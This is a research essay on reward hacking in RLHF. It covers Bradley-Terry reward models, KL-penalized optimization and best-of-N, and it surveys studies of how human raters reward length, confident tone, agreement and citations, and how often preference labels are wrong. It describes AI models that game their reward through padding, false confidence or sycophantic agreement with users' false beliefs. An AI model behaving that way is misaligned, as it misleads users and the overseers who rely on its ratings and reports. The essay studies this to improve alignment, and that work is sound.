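# Reward exploits that lie inside the training distribution

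## How a learned reward is made, and what counts as inside its training distribution

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments of their answers. Raters compare pairs of answers to the same question. A second model, the reward model, learns from those comparisons to score any answer, and further training makes the language model more likely to give high-scoring answers. Developers use RLHF for qualities that nobody has managed to write down as a rule, such as helpfulness or tone. But the scores are only predictions of human approval, and a language model can learn to earn higher scores without giving better answers, which researchers call reward hacking.

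An *in-distribution exploit* is a behavior that raises the reward score without improving quality, through responses of a sort common in the training data. For example, an answer padded to twice its useful length may score well because raters tended to pick longer answers, and the training data contain many long answers. Some other reward hacks produce bizarre text, such as a rare word repeated because the repetition happens to score well. Whether in-distribution exploits are possible, and how much they matter, depends on how the reward is made and on what "in-distribution" means.

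### From a prompt to a score

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) divides reinforcement learning from human feedback into feedback collection, reward modeling and policy optimization. The process starts from a language model that can already answer questions. A model trained only on web text continues whatever text it receives. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) shows one such model completing a line about the American president of 2006 with stray facts about governors and calendar years. Developers therefore first train the model on examples of questions with good answers. The result is called a *policy*, a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. The policy before any optimization against the reward is the *base policy*.

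For each of many prompts, developers sample two responses from the base policy and ask a rater which is better. The prompt, the two responses and the rater's choice make up one item of *preference data*. InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model whose training became a template for the field, used only 33,000 prompts for its reward model and 31,000 for the optimization that followed, according to Lambert. Later recipes run through many more rounds. Where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics, developers now often reward the correct result directly, but they still use learned rewards where no such check exists.

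The reward model is usually itself a language model, with a small extra layer that turns its final internal state into a single number. To train it, developers need a rule that connects two scores with one choice, and the standard rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. For a prompt x and two responses A and B, with r for the score:

P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

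The further A's score is above B's, the more likely a rater is to pick A. If the scores are equal, the chance is even. With a one-point lead, a rater picks A 73% of the time, and with a two-point lead, 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Adding ten points to every score would change nothing, because only the differences between scores matter.

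The rule also converts choice rates into score differences. If raters choose A over B in 73 of 100 comparisons, the best-fitting scores put A one point ahead. A gets the same lead whether it is the better answer and some raters were careless, or it is the worse answer and most raters were fooled by it.

Training optimizes a score called the *proxy reward*, and the quality that score is meant to represent is the *true reward*. Casper and colleagues trace the gap between them to the rater. The reward model is trained on human approval because ratings of what is really desirable aren't available, so a policy can raise its score by exploiting any difference between approval and desirability. They class this among the fundamental limitations of RLHF, which are problems that developers can lessen by doing RLHF better but can fully overcome only with a different method. This classification is a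 judgment from a survey of the field, not a measurement of the gap's size.

### Optimizing against the score

With a reward model in hand, developers train the policy to produce responses that score well. They rarely let it chase the score without limit. The usual objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from the base policy, which is written π₀ below:

maximize over π: E[r(x, y)] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π₀)

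The goal is to maximize the average score minus a penalty for distance from the base policy, which is the starting point. The KL divergence measures that distance. To compute it, sample responses from the new policy, divide each response's probability under the new policy by its probability under the base policy, and average the logarithms of these ratios. The result is zero when the policy hasn't changed, and its unit is the nat. The number β is the *tilt strength*. A larger β makes the penalty smaller, so the policy moves further from the base. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses β in this sense. Lambert and many others use β for the strength of the penalty, which is the inverse of the β here, so a large β in their notation keeps the policy close to the base.

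*Best-of-N* sampling is a simpler method that leaves the policy's parameters unchanged. The system draws N responses from the base policy, scores them with the reward model and returns the highest-scoring one. A larger N means harder optimization. Lambert notes that commercial chat products use related techniques in their more expensive tiers. He adds that reinforcement learning typically moves a policy much further, in KL terms, than best-of-N does.

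Shapira and colleagues treat both best-of-N and reinforcement learning as ways of reweighting the base policy's own responses toward those with high scores. This is exact for best-of-N, but for reinforcement learning it describes the ideal solution of the objective, which training algorithms approximate when they run close to convergence.

### What reward hacking is

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the term its first formal definition. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance by the true reward. To say when this can happen, they compare policies. Write J for the average reward that a policy earns. A proxy and a true reward are *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

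J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) while J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

In other words, some change of policy raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. The condition for an in-distribution exploit is slightly weaker, because the true reward only has to fail to rise.

Their first example is a household robot whose owner wants the attic, bedroom and kitchen clean and values each room equally. If the proxy rewards cleaning only the attic, then cleaning the attic alone scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms, but is worth less to the owner. The proxy and the owner's true reward are therefore a hackable pair. If the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom and leaves out only the kitchen, no choice of rooms produces such a reversal, so the omission does no harm. Whether the pair is hackable here depends on which rooms the proxy leaves out and how much they are worth. Nothing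 in either case is unfamiliar to the robot, and the definition of hackability has no condition about unfamiliar inputs.

Skalse and colleagues also prove that harmless omissions are rare when the range of possible policies is wide. Their theorem covers any set that contains some policy together with every small adjustment of that policy's probabilities. On such a set, two rewards that each distinguish between policies can avoid being hackable only if they rank all the policies identically. The theorem applies even under a KL penalty, because a language model gives every possible response at least a tiny probability, so the policies within any fixed KL distance of the base policy, however small, form such a set. A proxy that ranks policies differently from the true reward is therefore hackable even when the policy must stay very close to the base policy.

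The theorem guarantees only that a harmful change exists within the allowed distance from the base policy. The harm may be negligible, and training may never produce that change. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked, and they wrote in 2022 that developers had usually been able to avoid hacking with some care. But the theorem does show that staying close to the base policy isn't enough on its own to make a flawed reward safe.

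### The off-distribution picture

Most explanations of reward hacking in language models start with responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. The purest version of the argument assumes that human judgment is perfect but too expensive to collect for every response, so developers train a reward model on the judgments they can afford. The model is accurate on responses like those the raters saw, but there are vastly more possible responses, and nothing ties its scores for the rest to human judgment. Some of those scores will be too high by chance. Optimization searches for high scores, so a strong enough search will tend to find the responses that the model overrates. Something similar happens with image classifiers. When researchers adjust an image step by step to maximize a classifier's score for "dog", they typically get a swirl of dog-like texture rather than a picture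 of a dog.

Several accounts of RLHF rest on this argument. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a popular alternative to training with a separate reward model, justifies the KL constraint as a way to keep the policy near the distribution on which the reward model is accurate. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical treatment that shares its title with Lambert's book, notes that the optimized policy may favor responses that were rare or absent in the preference data, so a good fit to those data doesn't guarantee anything about the policy's behavior. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, describes reward hacking as a shift toward regions that the preference data constrain poorly.

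*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) studies a reward model trained on responses from the base policy. As training moves the policy away from that starting point, the reward model stops being the best available approximation of human preferences for the responses the policy now produces. The paper shows that even unlimited preference data from the base policy would not generally fix this, because the reward model cannot represent human preferences exactly and was fitted to the base policy's responses. Its remedy is to retrain the reward model during the run, giving more weight to old comparisons whose responses the current policy would be likely to produce. On a summarization task and a chatbot task, correcting for the shift in this way led to better final policies than standard training.

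However, the correction reuses the old labels, so if raters preferred the worse answer in a comparison, the retrained reward model learns that preference again, perhaps with more weight. Ackermann and colleagues measure accuracy against human preferences, so they don't count a human mistake as an error of the reward model. The pure form of the argument does the same explicitly by assuming perfect judgment. Both arguments address cases that correct labels don't cover, not mistakes in the labels themselves.

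Remedies that assume exploits lie outside the reward model's training distribution apply only to exploits that do. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of the field, groups many of these remedies as ways to limit the policy's drift from a trusted reference. It concedes that reducing optimization pressure does not repair a reward signal that is unreliable to begin with. Lambert's examples of over-optimization include verbose, confident-sounding answers that score well without helping, and repetitions of rare tokens (the word fragments from which models build text) that raise the score through a quirk of the reward model. Only the repeated tokens fit comfortably with the assumption that exploits lie outside the training distribution.

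### Three senses of "inside the distribution"

Part of the difficulty is that people use "inside the training distribution" for at least three different things.

"Inside the training distribution" can mean that the response could have come from the base policy. Taken literally, this excludes nothing, because, as Ackermann and colleagues point out, the last step of a language model's computation gives every completion, even gibberish, a probability above zero. This definition is useful only with a threshold, such as "would turn up within a thousand samples". Best-of-N with a small N meets any reasonable threshold, because every response it returns is a sample from the base policy.

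"Inside the training distribution" can also mean that *the single response looks typical*, with length, vocabulary and content that resemble those in the preference data. This test can give a different answer from the first sense. A base policy sampled a million times will produce some very odd responses, and best-of-N with a very large N can select one of them. Conversely, any particular two-hundred-word answer is extremely improbable as an exact sequence but may still look ordinary.

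Finally, it can mean that *the share of responses with a given feature has not changed*. This is a property of the whole policy and can't be judged from a single response. If 30% of the base policy's answers have some feature and 76% of the new policy's answers have it, the new policy has left the old distribution, even if each answer is one the base policy might have given.

An invented example shows how the senses differ. A user writes that antibiotics cure the flu and asks how many days to take them. The claim is false, since a virus causes flu and antibiotics do not act on viruses. Suppose that out of 100 answers from the base policy, 30 go along with the claim and suggest a number of days, while the other 70 correct it. If developers draw pairs of answers at random for raters to compare, 42% of the pairs will contain one agreeing answer and one correcting answer, so the reward model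 gets plenty of evidence on this contrast. Suppose also that raters, who may share the user's belief or simply like the friendlier tone, pick the agreeing answer in 73% of those pairs. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, the agreeing answer then gets a reward one point higher. The reward model has learned this preference accurately from its training data, without extrapolating. The fault is a systematic label error, which more labels do not average out because raters keep making the mistake in the same direction.

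If we now apply best-of-N with N = 4 and assume for simplicity that the score depends only on agreement, the system returns a correction only if all four samples are corrections. This happens with probability 0.7⁴, or 24%, so the share of agreeing answers rises from 30% to 76%. The new policy is inside the distribution in the first sense, because every returned answer came from the base policy. It is also inside in the second sense, because each answer looks like the hundreds of agreeing answers that raters saw, but it is far outside in the third.

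Raising the share of agreeing responses from 30% to 76% adds only about 0.45 nats of KL divergence. If agreement had been a one-in-a-million response under the base policy, raising it to 76% would have added about 10 nats. A KL penalty therefore discourages a policy from taking up strange responses much more than from shifting its weight among common ones.

A larger N, or a reward that penalized agreement elsewhere, would change the figures, and a real score would depend on much besides agreement, but the structure would remain. Shapira and colleagues define sycophancy as a rate of this kind, namely how often, on average, the policy agrees with the user on prompts that state the user's false belief. A test for sycophancy therefore has to count agreement over many responses.

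Counting is not enough either. Preference training is meant to change how often a model does things, so a changed share is not evidence of a fault. If the raters had preferred corrections in 73% of the mixed pairs, the same four samples would have raised the share of corrections from 70% to more than 99%, and people would have called the training a success. Telling a good change from a bad one requires knowing which answers are right, and the raters in the example did not know.

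This difference between how typical each response is and the makeup of the whole set is central to the discussion of in-distribution exploits. The main question is whether a policy can exploit its reward using only familiar responses, meaning responses of a kind that raters have seen and judged. The off-distribution picture rules this out because it places the reward's errors where labels are lacking. The policy in the antibiotics example can do it, but only because the raters err often and in the same direction. Whether real raters do so is an empirical question.

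## Why people misjudge AI answers

Raters who judge answers by the same visible features err in the same direction when those features are misleading. Reading an answer takes a minute or two, but checking its claims can take much longer and may need knowledge that the rater lacks. A rater who doesn't check has to go by *cues*, visible features that often accompany a good answer, such as length, a confident tone or a list of references. Since the 1950s, psychologists have described judgment as inferring a quality that people can't observe, such as accuracy, from cues only loosely connected with it.

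People paid to rate AI answers have little time to check facts. For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) paid crowdworkers £0.60 to look for errors in a pair of model answers. Median pay came to more than £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes, although the instructions asked workers to check facts on Google or Wikipedia. A different group gave the same answers an overall score from 1 to 5, and the researchers estimated how much each kind of error lowered that score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it the most, while factual errors lowered it far less. A refusal is obvious, but a rater has to know the correct date or look it up to notice a false one.

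First impressions also affect judgments that should be separate. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues included some answers to a different question. Workers correctly marked these as irrelevant but also marked them as factually wrong more often, even though their instructions were to judge facts regardless of the question.

### Fluency, length and confidence

Text that is easy to read tends to seem true. With a human writer, clear and well-organized prose is some evidence of knowledge, because people find it hard to write clearly about things they don't understand. Language models write fluently whether or not they are right. Fewer than 1% of the answers in Hosking and colleagues' first study had grammar or spelling errors, so fluency could hardly help anyone tell good answers from bad ones.

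*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people can judge whether a language model's answer is correct just by reading it. In the first experiment, 122 participants each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, and they got between 50% and 63% of the questions right. Participants gave a correct answer a higher estimate than an incorrect one 59% to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With the probabilities that the models themselves assigned to their answers, the figure was 75% to 78%. The models therefore had useful information about which answers were doubtful, but readers could get little of it from the explanations.

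Readers may infer from a long answer that someone has taken trouble over it. This inference fails when the extra words are padding or elaborate a mistake. In a second experiment, with 179 other participants, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. Participants were more confident in an answer when it came with a long explanation (typically 64 to 115 words) than with a short one (24 to 34 words), and least confident when it had none. Those who read the long explanations were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

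People also tend to prefer longer answers when they rate answers to their own questions. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzed PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 people rated 29,347 answers from 21 models. Among answers to the same prompt, length was the measured feature most strongly associated with ratings. An answer one standard deviation longer than its rivals scored about 5.6 points higher on a 100-point scale, after adjustment for which model wrote it. This is a correlation, and the median answer had only 57 words, so many of the longer ones may well have been more useful.

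Some people know that they like longer answers. In written comments, about a quarter of PRISM's participants asked at least once for longer or more detailed answers, and those who did also gave length more weight in their ratings. But length may also influence ratings less openly, by making answers seem better in other ways. Participants had rated the importance of factual, informative answers at 89 out of 100 on average, and they perceived longer answers as more factual and informative. A rater who claims to have chosen the more factual answer may therefore sincerely believe it, partly because the answer was longer. Telling the rater to value accuracy would not correct this, because they already believe they are doing so.

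Confidence is a more misleading cue because it can hide the errors that raters are looking for. People who know a subject tend to speak about it with more assurance, but a developer can change a model's tone with one line of instructions. Hosking and colleagues told models to answer either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively, as if very knowledgeable. Crowdworkers marked factual errors in the answers, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves. The table leaves out refusals.

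| Instructed tone | Answers that crowdworkers marked as factually wrong | Answers that the researchers marked as factually wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. The researchers checked only about sixty answers in each of five styles, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% could easily be chance. They also knew what they were testing. But the crowdworkers' error rate was more than half of the researchers' rate for cautious answers and only about a tenth for assertive ones, and a few disputed cases can't explain so large a contrast. Linguistic complexity had no such effect, as the crowdworkers found errors at nearly the same rate in simple and complex answers.

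### Agreement

Raters tend to find an answer sensible when it agrees with their view. This is reasonable up to a point, since someone who is usually right can expect accurate sources to agree with them. But when a rater is wrong, the correct answer looks mistaken to them.

Several experiments have found that people think better of a model that takes their side. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants had more confidence in a sycophantic model's competence and rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes other experiments in which users rated sycophantic answers higher in quality and considered sycophantic models less biased.

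More recent work suggests that people dislike contradiction more than they enjoy flattery. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of the same model: one told to put accuracy first, one told to be mildly agreeable, one told to be strongly agreeable, and one left unmodified. On a test in which a user repeatedly pushed for a different answer, the accuracy-first version was right 81.9% of the time, the unmodified version 59.6% and the strongly agreeable version 8.7%. The researchers then randomly assigned people to one of the versions. 200 people discussed policy questions with it, and another 198 got feedback on emails they had written. Participants found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and trusted it less than the unmodified one. They rated the two agreeable versions no better than the unmodified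 one.

*Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) reports that participants rated neutral or affirmative answers higher than critical ones, but that ratings fell when the validation became excessive. If this pattern holds for preference data, a model can get most of the available approval just by not correcting people.

This evidence doesn't directly show that raters mistake false answers for true ones. Policy questions such as whether to adopt a four-day week have no agreed answer, so Naveed and Fain's ratings measure how people react to disagreement, not whether they can spot errors. The participants were also discussing their own opinions and writing. Someone hired to judge answers to a stranger's question has less at stake, and an answer that agrees with the stranger should sway them mainly when they share the stranger's belief.

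### Citations and formatting

References make an answer look researched and verifiable. Few readers follow the links, so a bad reference can be as persuasive as a good one. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) tested this in a preregistered experiment with 4,927 participants representative of American adults. Participants read AI-generated search answers on subjects such as gun control and vaccine schedules, some with reference links and some without. Links increased trust, and broken or invented links increased it as much as valid ones.

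In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) attached zero, one or five citations to a chatbot's answers and made some of the citations random. Even random citations increased trust. Participants who checked the citations trusted the answers less, although people who are already suspicious may be more likely to check.

Users' votes for one answer over another show a pattern similar to their trust ratings on questionnaires. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes from users of a public website that shows two anonymous models' answers side by side. In a sample of 800 conversations, they used a language model to classify each citation by whether the linked page supported the claim. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.285 in a Bradley-Terry model of the votes, and irrelevant ones had 0.273. Both effects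 are small, since a score lead of 0.28 turns an even contest into a 57% chance of winning, but irrelevant citations were associated with winning votes almost as strongly as supporting ones.

Experts who can open the sources judge citations differently from ordinary users. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 12,249 comparisons that 102 researchers made between answers to scientific questions. A one-standard-deviation lead in the number of citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points, while a similar lead in the diversity of its sources raised it by 1.8. In a second, much smaller dataset, PhD-level annotators penalized answers whose citations did not match their reference lists. *SciArena* (2025), which describes the platform the 102 researchers used, also reports a clear preference for citations that support the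 claims beside them. Because these researchers differed from ordinary users in expertise, in access to the sources and in the questions they asked, we can't tell which of the three explains the difference in their judgments.

The evidence on formatting is thinner. Chen and colleagues found that people rated answers with more lists, headings and bold lines slightly higher and perceived them as more helpful. Organized text may look authoritative, but it is also easier to use, and these data don't separate the two explanations.

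### Rare errors in mostly correct answers

In Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, roughly half the answers were wrong, yet people could barely tell which ones. Errors may be even harder to notice when they are rare. Radiologists and baggage screeners miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the *prevalence effect*.

Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, examined this effect in people who label data for machine learning. They first reanalyzed laboratory experiments in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous "blast" cells and others. Students missed a larger share of the blast cells when those cells were rarer. When blast cells made up 10% of the images, the average student missed 51.1% of the blast cells.

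They then ran a field experiment with 290 users of DiagnosUs, a platform where people compete to label medical images. The true share of blast cells stayed at 20%. The researchers varied the share of blast cells among the test images on which users received feedback, and whether users answered yes or no or estimated a probability. When 20% of the feedback images were blast cells, individual users missed around 35% to 40% of the blast cells in the unlabeled set, whichever way they answered. When half the feedback images were blast cells, they missed fewer but raised more false alarms. The mistakes carried over to image classifiers trained on the users' labels. With 20% blast cells in the feedback images and yes-or-no answers, the pooled labels missed 28% of blast cells and the classifiers missed 24%.

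Raters who read mostly correct AI answers work under conditions similar to those in these studies, since they seldom see a false claim and may never learn of the ones they missed. It is reasonable to infer that they will miss a larger share of false claims as models make fewer of them. This is so far only an inference, because nobody in these studies judged written answers, and choosing the better of two answers is a different task from spotting an abnormal cell.

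Such misses can come from a reasonable habit. The students knew the share of blast cells in advance, and when only one cell in ten is cancerous, calling a doubtful cell normal is usually correct. Likewise, a rater who accepts a good model's doubtful answers will usually be right, but will be wrong mainly about the few errors the labels were supposed to catch.

### Why more raters do not cure a shared mistake

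The usual remedy for unreliable raters is to ask several and take the majority. Suppose that five people judge the same comparison independently, and that each has the same probability e of choosing the worse answer. The majority is wrong if three, four or five of them are wrong:

P(majority wrong) = 10e³(1 − e)² + 5e⁴(1 − e) + e⁵

If five raters judge an answer independently and each has a 20% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong about 6% of the time. If each has a 60% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong about 68% of the time, and adding raters makes this worse. With 101 raters, the majority would be wrong about 98% of the time. This happens even though the raters don't confer or copy one another, because the same answer misleads most of them.

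Epping and colleagues saw this in the laboratory data. When 10% of the images showed blast cells and the average student missed just over half of those, groups of seven students deciding by majority missed even more. In most other conditions, where individuals were right more than half the time, taking the majority reduced the errors.

To predict whether pooling raters' votes will help, a developer needs to know how errors are spread over the questions as well as the average error rate. Suppose a third of comparisons set a confidently worded false answer against a hesitantly worded true one, and 60% of raters choose the false answer, while nobody errs on the rest. The average rater is wrong 20% of the time, as in the harmless case above. But a majority vote of five raters is wrong on 68% of the difficult third, or about 23% of all comparisons, slightly worse than one rater alone.

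A reward model trained on every rater's vote, rather than on the majority choice, still scores the worse answer higher whenever most raters prefer it.

### Cues that do track quality

Raters use cues such as length because they often work. *JudgmentBench* (2026) tested whether human raters preferred the better of two answers, using answers that its researchers had constructed to differ in quality. Always choosing the longer answer would have been right in 99.3% of comparisons, while the raters picked the better one only 66.9% of the time. The researchers later reversed the lengths and asked raters to judge again, but they still could not tell whether raters were favoring length or responding to substance.

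Some apparent bias toward length may be a preference for content. *SciArena* reports that the researchers who compared answers on its platform favored longer ones, though less strongly than users of general-purpose sites did. Hou and colleagues found no significant preference for length in comparisons from the same platform after accounting for citations and for how much unique content each answer had.

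However, a cue that works for one set of answers may fail for another. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), AI judges marked answers against a list of criteria. Among answers to the same question, longer ones scored higher, because meeting more criteria took more words. But one family of models wrote answers more than twice as long as another's, and the two families' average scores were almost equal. Length therefore indicated completeness only among answers written in a similar style. Training a model on human approval can change its style in this way, by rewarding extra words whether or not they add anything.

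If developers trained raters to disregard length, or cut every answer to the same size, they would lose some real information along with the bias, and the labels could get worse. It may be better to make the cue more accurate. Steyvers and colleagues tried this with confidence by selecting cases from their second experiment in which an explanation's wording matched the model's internal confidence, with "I am not sure" for doubtful answers and "I am sure" for likely ones. In those cases, people's estimates came closer to the models' accuracy, and people distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than they had with ordinary explanations. The researchers picked out these cases after the fact, so they did not test a model that always spoke this way. Such a model's wording would also have to keep matching its confidence through any later training on human approval, which tends to favor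 confident wording.

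## How often preference labels are wrong

Researchers can estimate how often preference labels are wrong by running a *re-annotation study*. They draw a random sample of labeled pairs, ask people who are better placed to judge the answers to label them again, and compare the new labels with the old. The new judges may have relevant training, more time, or tools such as a search engine. Researchers hide the original labels from them because seeing an earlier verdict might sway their judgment. The sample is random because a set of suspicious-looking pairs would show what errors look like but not how common they are.

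### Noise, disagreement and systematic error

An old and a new label can differ for several reasons. The first rater may have misread a sentence or lost concentration, and would have chosen differently on another day, which is label noise. Two careful people may want different things from an answer. For example, one may prefer brevity and the other detail, in which case neither label is wrong. Or the first rater may have made a systematic label error, a mistake that most raters would make in the same direction.

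Counting the differences can't separate these cases. Suppose that 1,000 pairs each contain a longer and a shorter answer, that the longer one is really better in 600 of them, and that two groups of raters each get 20% of the pairs wrong.

| | Errors where the longer answer is better (600 pairs) | Errors where the shorter answer is better (400 pairs) | Pairs in which raters chose the longer answer |
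|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 120 (20%) | 80 (20%) | 560 |
| Bias toward length | 30 (5%) | 170 (42.5%) | 740 |

Suppose a reward model's only input is length, and the longer answer is better in 60% of pairs. With perfect labels, the Bradley-Terry rule would score the longer answer 0.4 points higher. Random errors reduce this lead to about 0.2, which weakens what the model learns, while biased errors raise it to about 1.0, so the model rewards length too much.

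To detect the bias, a study has to compare the error rates in the two columns. This requires knowing which answer in each pair was really better and which one had the feature. Most published figures combine the two columns, so they can't show the bias.

### Wrong answers that raters preferred

HH-RLHF is a public dataset from Anthropic with about 161,000 training comparisons, which raters made for helpfulness and harmlessness. It records only a chosen and a rejected answer for each comparison. In *Wait, that's not an option*, Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024) checked some of its labels after noticing that Meta had let raters for Llama 3.1 write their own answer when neither option was satisfactory.

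The researchers used GPT-4o to pick out the mathematics questions, whose answers can be checked without relying on taste. They drew 50 examples at random, and three annotators checked whether the answer the original rater preferred was accurate. Over 40% of the preferred answers were incorrect.

A sample of 50 gives an imprecise estimate. If we take the result as 20 out of 50, the standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 50), or about 7 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 28% to 54% (by Wilson's method, which suits small samples). The interval accounts only for sampling error, not for mistakes by the three annotators. It also applies only to mathematics questions, which are a small and unusual part of a dataset made up mostly of conversation.

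A preferred answer can be wrong without the label being wrong, because the rejected answer may be worse. In one example that Góral and colleagues print, a user asks for the square root of 9. The preferred answer is 3.16 and the rejected answer is 3, so the label is plainly wrong. In another, the user asks for z in 23z + 3 = 10, where the solution is about 0.30. The preferred answer is 0.7 and the rejected answer is 2.6, so a rater who had to choose could reasonably prefer the closer one. Because the annotators checked only the preferred answers, the share of mistaken labels could be well below 40%.

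A wrong preferred answer can still do harm when developers use it as an example for the model to imitate. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) followed earlier practice and used HH-RLHF's preferred answers this way in the first stage of training. When both answers in a pair are bad, a reward model learns only that one is worse, but a language model trained to imitate the preferred answer learns to produce the less bad one.

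The annotators marked only correctness, so their result doesn't show whether the wrong answers shared a feature, such as length or confidence, that had attracted the original raters.

### What better-placed judges add

Having people reread the same answers may not help much if they still have no way to check them. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), Liu, Zeng and colleagues had the same annotators check three similar sets of public preference pairs under different conditions. They then trained a reward model on each checked set and averaged its scores over several benchmarks. The average was 71.0 before any of this data was added.

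The annotators' work raised the average by 0.4 points when they had only the conversation and the two answers. The gain was 1.1 points when they also had a description of the task and of what a good answer would need, and 3.2 points under the full protocol. That protocol required them to use a search engine for factual claims and to instruct a language model to run any code. They could also consult other models, as long as they made the final judgment themselves.

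Before the experiment, reward models trained on the three sets differed by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain may not reflect a real improvement. The 3.2-point gain is too large to explain this way. It suggests that many of the useful corrections depended on information that isn't visible in the answers. The benchmark scores show that the checked data were more useful, but they don't measure how many of the original labels were wrong.

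Reported error rates also depend on what researchers count as an error. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) puts annotation errors at less than 0.1% of its data, but it counts only contradictions, in which the preferred answer of a pair has a lower quality grade than the rejected one. For the specialist material, six experts graded the answers, and a grade stood only if at least two of them agreed. If a rater prefers a false answer and also grades it as good, the labels are consistent and the error isn't counted, so the rate of factual mistakes could be much higher than 0.1%.

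Other researchers keep error rates low by discarding difficult cases. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) is a test for reward models that judge answers about images. For its knowledge and mathematics questions, it kept only answers that recruited experts considered fully correct, and paired each with an incorrect one. It dropped general comparisons when three annotators gave three different verdicts or the majority saw no difference. This makes the test cleaner, but it removes comparisons where ordinary labels are least reliable.

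### When experts disagree

Experts often disagree with one another, which limits their use as a reference for checking other people's labels. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) analyzed MultiPref, a public dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 comparisons between answers from six models. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of the items, either because they chose opposite winners or because only one of them called a tie. Replacing one expert with the other would therefore change the reference label on about half the items.

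Jha compared experts with crowdworkers on the 2,885 MultiPref items where both experts agreed with each other and both crowdworkers did too. The two groups gave different labels on 23.6% of these items and named opposite winners on 9.2%. Jha considers the 9.2% a lower bound, since items on which people agree are probably easier. But across all of MultiPref, the rate of opposite winners ranges from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending on how one counts a group whose members disagree. In a second dataset, MT-Bench, the benchmark's creators and a group of recruited experts named opposite winners on 8.5% of 246 comparable items.

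Yet when Jha ranked the six models by how often they won, the expert labels and the crowd labels produced the same order. Both results can hold because a win rate is an average over thousands of comparisons. If crowdworkers wrongly favor a model in some comparisons and wrongly reject it in others, most of the mistakes cancel. Switching from expert to crowd labels moved the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points, while four of the five gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were at least 2.5 points.

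Luck also played a part. The two closest models were only 0.8 points apart, and Jha estimates a 38% chance that they would have swapped places. With ten models spread over the same range, changing the raters would change at least one model's rank 86% of the time.

The disagreement on individual items matters more than the stable ranking when training a reward model. The reward model learns from each comparison and the text of both answers, so errors that cancel out in the ranking may still teach it to favor one kind of answer. For example, if crowdworkers favor confident answers and all six models write confidently about equally often, no model gains an advantage and the ranking stays the same, but the reward model learns to reward confidence. Jha expects reward models to inherit the disagreement but did not test this.

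He tested language models as judges, which many developers now use in place of human raters. Three openly available models agreed more often with the crowd majority than with the expert majority, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. He suggests that these models may have learned crowdworkers' tastes from their own preference training, but he could not check this. If so, using a language model as the better-placed judge in a re-annotation study could hide the errors the study was meant to find.

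### The same rater twice

When two people disagree, it is hard to tell a mistake from a difference in taste, but taste is a less likely explanation when one person gives different verdicts on the same answer. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for such inconsistencies in PRISM, whose participants rated answers on a 100-point scale. They found 683 cases where one person had rated two nearly identical exchanges. The ratings differed by at least 15 points in 136 of these cases (19.9%).

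For the median rater, however, 56.4% of pairs were inconsistent. Both figures could be right if a few people contributed many pairs and rated them consistently. The difference makes it hard to give a single rate for the whole dataset.

In 44 of the inconsistent cases, the prompt, answer and model were exactly the same. The researchers judged that in 25 of these the rater had no real preference. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In another 14 cases, the rater seemed to have weighed competing considerations differently each time. For example, one person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether a celebrity was a good role model, which might seem balanced or evasive. The researchers selected these 44 cases for being inconsistent, so the breakdown can't be used to estimate how often inconsistency occurs.

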